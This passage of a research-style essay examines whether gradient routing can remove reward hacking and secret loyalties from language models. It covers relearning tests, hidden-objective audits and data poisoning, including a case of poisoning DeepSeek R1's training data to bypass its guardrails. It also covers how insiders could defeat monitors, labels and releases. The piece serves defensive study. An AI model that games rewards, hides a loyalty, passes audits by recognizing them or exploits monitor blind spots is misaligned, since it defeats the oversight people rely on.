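Suppose a word belongs in one position out of ten, and an ordinary model gives it a probability of 90% wherever it belongs. If ablation subtracts 10 from the word's score everywhere, that probability falls to 0.04% and the loss at those positions rises from 0.1 to 7.8. Calibration can add the 10 back, which restores the original predictions exactly and returns the loss to 0.1. A model that has really lost the word's use doesn't distinguish the positions where it belongs from the others. Adding a constant to the word's score makes it more likely everywhere, so the best this model can do is give it 10% in every position, for a loss of 2.3 where it belongs.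 Calibration therefore distinguishes the two models, although their losses may have been equally high before it.

The correction would be useful for a model like the story model that left out the word "tree", but it only works on suppression that is the same in every context. If a model withholds an answer only when a question looks dangerous, a constant for each token won't undo that.

Reward hacking needs a different check, because training might remove only the model's tendency to start cheating. A tester could write the first line of a cheating solution and let the model continue. If it then cheated much more often than a model that had never learned to cheat, the disposition would probably still be there. Ward and colleagues don't report such a test, but they include several useful control runs.

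The most important of these is the run without routing, which left cheating at about 22% in Countdown. The model from that run also cheated on about 25% of LeetCode programming problems and 3% of HumanEval programming problems, compared with 10% and 1% with GRAFT.

Another control model was trained only in the anchor environment, on LeetCode problems with no opportunity to cheat. It cheated on about 9% of the LeetCode problems in the later test and under 1% of the HumanEval problems, and it solved more of both sets than the GRAFT model did. This strengthens the suspicion that anchor training contributed to GRAFT's good behaviour on LeetCode. Anchor training less easily explains the Countdown result, since on its own it improved performance there only slightly.

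Ward and colleagues also ran the removable adapter alone, on top of the frozen original model, and concluded that by the end of training cheating was entirely localized there. This test complements deletion because a model might cheat with both adapters on but with neither one alone, in which case each adapter must hold part of what the behaviour needs. The released model would then behave well but still contain one part, and later training would only have to supply the other. For a covert goal, the retained adapter might hold the habit of looking for a chance to help the principal, while the removable adapter held the decision to act.

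The retained part may still cheat even if the removable part cheats without it, because both could have learned the behaviour. Both parts also run on top of the frozen original model, which already cheated on 4.7% of Countdown problems. "Localized" here can therefore only mean that the cheating added by reinforcement learning depends on the removable adapter.

### How fast should a disposition come back?

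Ward and colleagues report no relearning test for GRAFT. The closest test they report is asking the model to cheat, which the 32-billion-parameter model never did in 99 tasks. This makes it unlikely that a plain instruction would trigger the disposition, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to further training.

A relearning test is harder to interpret for a disposition than for knowledge. In the network with 100 answers, a broad and rapid return was a sign that the answers had never left. But a disposition may be something like the gate. In the earlier account, loyal behaviour is the product of an aim, the ability to recognize an occasion and the skill to act. If routing works perfectly and the developer deletes the aim, the model is exactly what it was before it was trained on the loyal examples. Retraining this model, or one that never had the aim, on a few loyal examples will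 produce the aim quickly, and the loyalty may spread to many situations at once, because both models already have the other two abilities.

The speed of relearning means little without a comparison. A tester could give the same examples of the behaviour to the released model, the model from before the training in question, and a model trained on perfectly filtered data. If the released model learns the behaviour from markedly fewer examples than the others, some of the disposition has probably survived.

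The tester should also try several amounts of retraining. The simple backdoor that Lamerton and Roger trained for comparison went from rare to reliable between 640 and 832 examples. Testing at a single amount would make two models look completely different if they were on either side of such a threshold, and the same if both were well before it or well after it. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained took about 60,000 conversations to reach a rate of 70%. If a model had supposedly lost this loyalty but returned to that rate after 5,000, that would be strong evidence that ablation had only suppressed it.

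For GRAFT, a relatively clean test would be to fine-tune the released model and the starting model on the same fixed set of cheating solutions and compare how quickly they learn to cheat. Putting the released model back into Countdown without a monitor would be a less clean test, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a cheat that the model happens to try. The released model cheats less often than the starting model, so it would probably relearn more slowly for that reason alone.

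A good result in such a test would be little evidence of security. Anyone who can fine-tune the released model could install a new loyalty in it, whether or not the old one is gone. Removing knowledge gives some protection because an attacker has to supply the missing material. However, Shilov and colleagues expect that SGTM, like filtering, would not stop someone from supplying it in the prompt. Removing a disposition leaves the model's skills intact by design, so an attacker has much less to restore.

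### Searching for a goal that nobody has named

All of these tests require the tester to know which behaviour to look for, but with a covert goal, the tester may have to discover it first. Lamerton and Roger summarize a blind version of this task that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. Red teams train models to have hidden objectives, and blue teams with varying degrees of access try to find them. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, recovered hidden objectives. Asking the model directly succeeded 0% of the time under realistic access.

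*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the exercise into a larger benchmark with an AI agent as the investigator. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty. There are four models for each behaviour. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. All of them then received either milder or stronger training not to confess.

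The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model and set its system prompt. In most runs it had one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool. The table gives some of the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
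|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's side, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three prompting tools were no better than conversation alone. The five tools that gave access to the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained from documents with the milder training against confession, and by about one percentage point on models trained from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that revealed good evidence on their own didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't pick out the relevant results, or failed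 to infer the right answer from them.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. With the best tool, it succeeded in 87% of runs on the easier models trained from documents. The same tool helped modestly on models trained from conversations, and that benefit largely disappeared when the models were trained more strongly against confessing. Someone who wanted to hide a loyalty would presumably choose the more difficult kind of model.

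Even 58% is probably optimistic for a real audit. The benchmark has an answer key, so the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas a real auditor with ten suspicions would have to test each one. The agent also knew there was something to find, which an auditor checking a model after ablation would not know.

Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty was harder to find. They tried five techniques that use only the model's output, with 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. Detection was 0% when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden loyalties, and still 0% when the auditor also knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best detection rate was 17%, and most were much lower.

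When Petri had full information about the loyalty, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations, but the same model without loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. A single rate therefore can't establish a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger repeated an audit of their 7-billion-parameter model with other politicians' names and got the loyal response 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. This comparison can check a suspected loyalty, but using it to search for an unknown one would take 100,000 conversations if there were 100 possible principals, 50 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair.

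Methods that examine or change a model's parameters may do better, though Lamerton and Roger didn't try any. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a method based on fine-tuning a limited number of parameters worked on all seven AuditBench models in the final test. The researchers had selected these from 13 models because they clearly showed their hidden behaviour when given suitable prompts. Each model had to show it on more than half of these prompts and differ from an unmodified model by reliably more than 20 percentage points. The result therefore applies to behaviours that are strong once somebody finds the right prompt.

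### Auditing a model after ablation

A clean audit should lower the estimated chance that a loyalty remains, but not by much. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a loyalty survived ablation, then runs an audit that detects such loyalties 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. It would fall to 6.7% if the detection rate were 35.5%, and stay at 10% if the rate were zero. Repeating the same audit helps only if the new attempts can find what the earlier ones missed, and a model that recognizes the audit and behaves well throughout would pass every time.

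Gradient routing gives an auditor one advantage, provided that the developer keeps the removable part. The audits of the narrow loyalty failed mainly because the auditor didn't know whom the model served. An auditor who can run the model with and without the removable part can look for the prompts on which the answers differ most. Those differences may reveal whom the model serves and when the loyalty appears. The auditor can then test the released model in those circumstances, where a weak remnant of the loyalty would be easiest to detect, and use the complete model's answers as the examples for a relearning test.

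This comparison can reveal only the effect of the removable part. If the retained part learned the whole loyalty because nobody flagged it, the two configurations would favour the principal equally.

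## Could an insider who controls training defeat the method?

An insider who controls the training code can defeat gradient routing by not running it. Whoever runs the method decides how it steers learning, so it protects users from that person only if someone else checks the work. An attacker with less access has a harder time, and how much harder depends on which steps they can change.

### Who might plant a secret loyalty?

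Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this concern in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They think the most likely principal is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. If governments and armies widely adopted that company's systems, the systems could help the principal seize power.

The report judged that it was then very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, because doing so took a lot of technical work and the deception that models had learned was basic and easy to discover. It expects both obstacles to weaken. More capable models could hide a loyalty better, especially from auditors who have weaker AI tools than the company or can't see the training data. And once AI systems do most of the research inside a company, an executive could have them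 do the work, with few people left to notice. A loyal model could then help make its successors loyal.

The monitor that flags examples for gradient routing may well be a language model that the same company built earlier. If that model already served the principal, it could leave unflagged the examples that teach the new model the covert goal.

Later work differs on who is most likely to try. *AI Integrity* ranks nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, partly because legal penalties deter insiders. Among insiders, it focuses particularly on executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. One precedent it cites is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which the company sold cars with software that made them run cleaner during official tests than on the road. It also identifies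 junior researchers as a concern, because they work directly on training runs and attract less attention than executives.

Some sources agree that the worst version is not yet possible. *AI Integrity* says that current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf without a trigger. Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and argues for developing defences before then.

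Two features of a secret loyalty may help the defender. First, it has to favour somebody in particular, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, describes as a starting point for detection. Second, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that installing one may require such unusual training that anyone with access to the training data could easily spot it. If so, the records of a training run could be more informative than the finished model.

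### What the method takes on trust

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says that preserving a model's integrity means preventing unauthorized or secret edits to its weights, training data or training infrastructure. Gradient routing adds several more things that need this protection.

| What has to be honest | What is lost if it isn't |
|---|---|
| The labels, or the monitor that produces them | Examples of the loyalty go unflagged, and the retained part can learn from them |
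| The rule that turns flags into masks | The flags may be accurate, but they no longer determine what learns from each example |
| The training code | Any assurance about which examples updated which parameters |
| Later training | The retained part can acquire the loyalty after the routing has finished |
| The deletion and the release | Users may receive a model that still contains the removable part, or a different model altogether |

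The control model that Ward and colleagues trained without routing illustrates the second row. After they deleted one adapter, it still cheated on about 22% of Countdown problems, whereas proper routing brought cheating close to zero. Someone who knew only that a monitor had run and that an adapter had been deleted could not have told which model they had.

Labels that mark an example as clean need more protection than labels that mark one as unwanted. In the scheme used by Shilov and colleagues, the model processes text labelled as clean with the removable part switched off, so that part can't absorb what the model learns from the text. Suppose that in the two-parameter network, training on flagged examples has raised $f$ to 0.8 while $r$ is still 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. If an unwanted example has no label, the remaining error is 0.2, so $r$ moves by 0.02. If someone has labelled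 the same example as clean, the network runs without $f$, the error is the full 1, and $r$ moves by 0.1. With repetition, $r$ reaches 0.1 if the example is unlabelled and 1 if it is falsely labelled as clean.

Anchor training in GRAFT has the same weak point, because it updates only the retained adapter. Honest mistakes in choosing the anchor examples may be tolerable. In the fine-tuning test on the 32-billion-parameter model, Ward and colleagues drew these examples at random from the unlabelled data, about 44% of which contained cheating, and the released model still behaved well. But the anchor examples made up only 1% of the unlabelled data, and nobody had chosen them to do harm. Ward and colleagues also warn that mistakes are less tolerable in reinforcement learning, because misbehaviour that earns a reward in anchor training could become more common as training continues.

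### Someone who can only supply data

The attacker with the least access puts text where a developer will collect it. *AI Integrity* reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, did this to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. He placed text in public code repositories that the developer used for training, and users could then exploit that text to bypass the model's safety guardrails.

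Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 malicious documents to create their simple backdoor, and that number stayed nearly constant as the models grew. The poisoned share of the training data can therefore shrink as datasets get larger. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 are one in four million, and a person who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing a malicious one.

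*AI Integrity* also cites work by Bowen and colleagues on 24 models, in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones. Shilov and colleagues found a more encouraging trend, with leakage falling as models grew. If larger models leak less but also need less leaked data to learn malicious behaviour, increasing model size could either improve or weaken security. The leakage experiments used Spanish stories and no poisoned documents, so they can't show which effect is larger.

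Gradient routing could still force an attacker to supply many more poisoned documents, provided that the monitor's mistakes are random. If a filter catches 98% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to supply about 12,500 to get 250 past it. If the developer routes the flagged documents instead of discarding them, the attacker needs 25,000 unflagged documents by the earlier estimate, and so has to supply about 1.25 million. That figure depends on the 1% leakage rate being accurate, but it shows why absorption is attractive as a defence against poisoning.

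The monitor's mistakes won't be random, though, if an attacker finds a kind of document that it always passes and supplies only that kind. The 98% detection rate then no longer matters, and filtering offers no protection. Gradient routing offers some if the removable part has learned something from other flagged documents that also applies to these. That could happen if the attacker adapts a known attack that the monitor usually recognizes, but not if nothing similar was ever flagged or if the data carry a trait without any visible sign of it.

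An attacker needs only one such case, which may barely change the average leakage. Suppose there are 100 behaviours, each learned by its own copy of the two-parameter network. For 99 of them, flagged examples have already brought $f$ to 0.8, so training on the unflagged examples leaves $r$ at 0.1. For the last one, nobody flagged any examples, and $r$ ends at 0.5. The average $r$ is 0.104, compared with 0.1 if there were no exception.

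The published experiments don't include an insider who controls training and tries to defeat the method. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues withheld labels artificially or relied on an ordinary classifier, and Ward and colleagues used simple blind spots or random labels. None of the resulting errors were designed to make the method fail.

Outsiders may be handicapped by not knowing how the monitor works. *AI Integrity* recommends keeping data filters confidential so that attackers can't test their documents against them, and the same reasoning applies to a monitor used for routing. *AI Integrity* also recommends recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic text. Hidden signals in innocuous data seem to pass only between models derived from the same base model, so a developer could use this record to decide which text to route based on its source.

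### Someone who controls the labels

An insider who controls the labels can choose the blind spot rather than search for it. With a reversed monitor, Ward and colleagues' addition model still cheated about 60% of the time. They had not designed the reversal to cause trouble, but the result suggests how much the choice of blind spot can matter.

The insider might not need to change individual labels. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Bowers and colleagues showed in 2026 that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples could install a backdoor in a constitutional classifier, a safety filter trained to apply a written set of rules. The filter's general robustness fell so little that red-teaming (testing by people who try to break the system) could miss the change. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, because those were added during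 pretraining. Still, the filter may be easier to compromise than the model it monitors.

Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at revealing a deliberate gap in a monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of a varied set of unwanted examples but misses every one that favours a particular principal. If those examples make up one in 10,000 of the test set, the gap lowers the overall detection rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

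Absorption might still help a little. If other people honestly label examples of loyalty to different principals, the removable part of the model could learn something that also applies to the loyalty the insider is protecting. How much would carry over is unknown, and an insider who controls every label could prevent it.

However, false labels leave evidence. If the developer keeps the training data and the original flags, another team can later run a different monitor over the same data and check where its flags differ from the originals. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggests that defenders may need monitoring tools from an independent source for this reason. Lamerton and Roger likewise conclude that monitoring the dataset should be a primary defence against narrow loyalties, because their audits of the finished models mostly failed.

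### Someone who controls the code or the release

Gradient routing gives no assurance against an insider who controls the training code. The code reads the flags, applies the masks, determines which data count as anchor examples and writes the log. Absorption is irrelevant here because it describes what happens when the code works as described.

Testing the finished model can't fully protect against an insider who controls training. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs can detect.

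An insider who controls the release can defeat the method even if training was done honestly, by skipping the deletion or deploying a different model. Forethought's research note treats this as purely a security problem that machine-learning techniques can't solve. Its author suspected in January 2026 that leading AI companies audited their models but didn't reliably prevent anyone from swapping a widely used one. If that is right, an attacker has little reason to tamper with the masks.

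Anyone with access to the released weights can easily check whether the removable part is gone or set to zero. But this doesn't show that the loyalty was ever in that part. Comparing the complete model with the released one could help an auditor, but the comparison is no more trustworthy than the person who supplies the two versions.

### Dividing the work

The obvious safeguard is to have different people label the data, train the model and release it. *AI Integrity* recommends requiring more than one person to approve dataset changes, filter changes and model deployments, and independently checking that the deployed model is the approved one. For gradient routing, one team could finalize the labels before training, a second could run the training, and a third could delete the removable part and release the resulting model.

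This arrangement limits what each person can do alone. The labelling team can't release an unapproved model, and the training team can't quietly change the flags. But the training team can still ignore the flags, so someone outside it must be able to check what the code did. And all three teams may report to the same executive, the person Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about most. They recommend security measures that hold even against senior executives, and concede that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They expect some safeguards, such as government oversight, to be harder for one person to remove.

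Separation also has drawbacks. *AI Integrity* notes that dividing a data pipeline among teams who can't see each other's work lowers productivity and may produce worse filters. It also concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole pipeline. And separation would provide little protection if the labeller, trainer and release engineer were all copies of one AI model and that model were loyal to someone.

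The teams could test one another with canaries, which are known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. *AI Integrity* proposes them for data filters. In gradient routing, a canary could test both the monitor, which should flag it, and the masks, which should then keep it from changing the retained parameters. Passing these tests would show that the system handled familiar cases, but it wouldn't rule out a deliberate gap, particularly if the person who made it knew what the canaries looked like.

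### Can anyone check how a model was trained?

An auditor can check whether a finished model has been altered by comparing the hash of the model in service with that of the approved version. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the hash. This check doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

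The alternative is to keep a record that allows someone to repeat the training. *AI Integrity* lists what this record might contain for each step, including the weights before and after it, the gradients, the batch of data and the random seed (the number that determines the run's random choices). Storage is a serious obstacle. One copy of the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes 200 gigabytes. Saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 20,000 terabytes for the weights alone.

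The records specific to gradient routing are tiny by comparison. One byte per training example can hold its flag and the mask it received, or a gigabyte for a billion examples. A developer could keep these records in write-once storage and save the weights less often. An auditor could then start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the training with the recorded data and masks, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

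In 2021, Jia and colleagues developed a check of this kind, called proof-of-learning, to let a trainer prove that a model's parameters came from the claimed training. Other researchers later found ways to forge such proofs. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed protocols for proving which data produced a model. In one, the trainer commits to the random seed in advance, which leaves less freedom to pick a convenient one afterwards. Another works because a model temporarily fits recent training examples unusually well, so a verifier can test a saved copy for signs that it had just been trained on the data in the log. These checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known against proof-of-learning.

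A small amount of poison is still hard to catch by sampling. If a run consists of 1,000 stretches and an auditor repeats 20 of them at random, the chance of including one particular altered stretch is 2%. Repeating 900 would raise it to 90% but take nearly as much compute as training the model again. *AI Integrity* also points out that large training runs are not exactly repeatable, so an auditor who gets a slightly different result may be unable to rule out tampering. Accepting small differences makes the check practical but could let small alterations through.

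Even a perfect repeat of the training run shows only that the model came from the declared data, code and labels, so someone still has to read the code and examine the labels. Repeating the run is still a real improvement, because it turns an insider's secret change into something other people can find. In its note, Forethought considers tamper-proof tracking of all training data, together with audits and protection against swapped models, the most effective way to reduce the risk. It expects the other two measures to be insufficient without the tracking.

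### What outside evaluators can see

People outside the developer could examine these records. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they would have access comparable to an employee's, enough to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

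Someone who observes training does not necessarily have its records, and Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were unsettled. OpenAI's terms became more specific on 16 November, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can receive saved copies of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and will assess, among other claims, the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. For this it gets relevant training data, behaviour that the monitors flagged and records of interventions in training.

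OpenAI's commitment covers some training records. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The difference matters for hidden loyalties because Apollo receives selected checkpoints and relevant data, and an evaluator can't confirm that the company left nothing out. To check a routed training run, an evaluator would need a complete record of flags, masks and later training, plus a way to confirm that the deployed model came from that run.

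Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full texts but would redact confidential information. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

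An evaluator's financial ties to the developer are another difficulty. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An executive who wanted to hide a loyalty in a model would have an obvious reason to influence who got the job and which records they saw.
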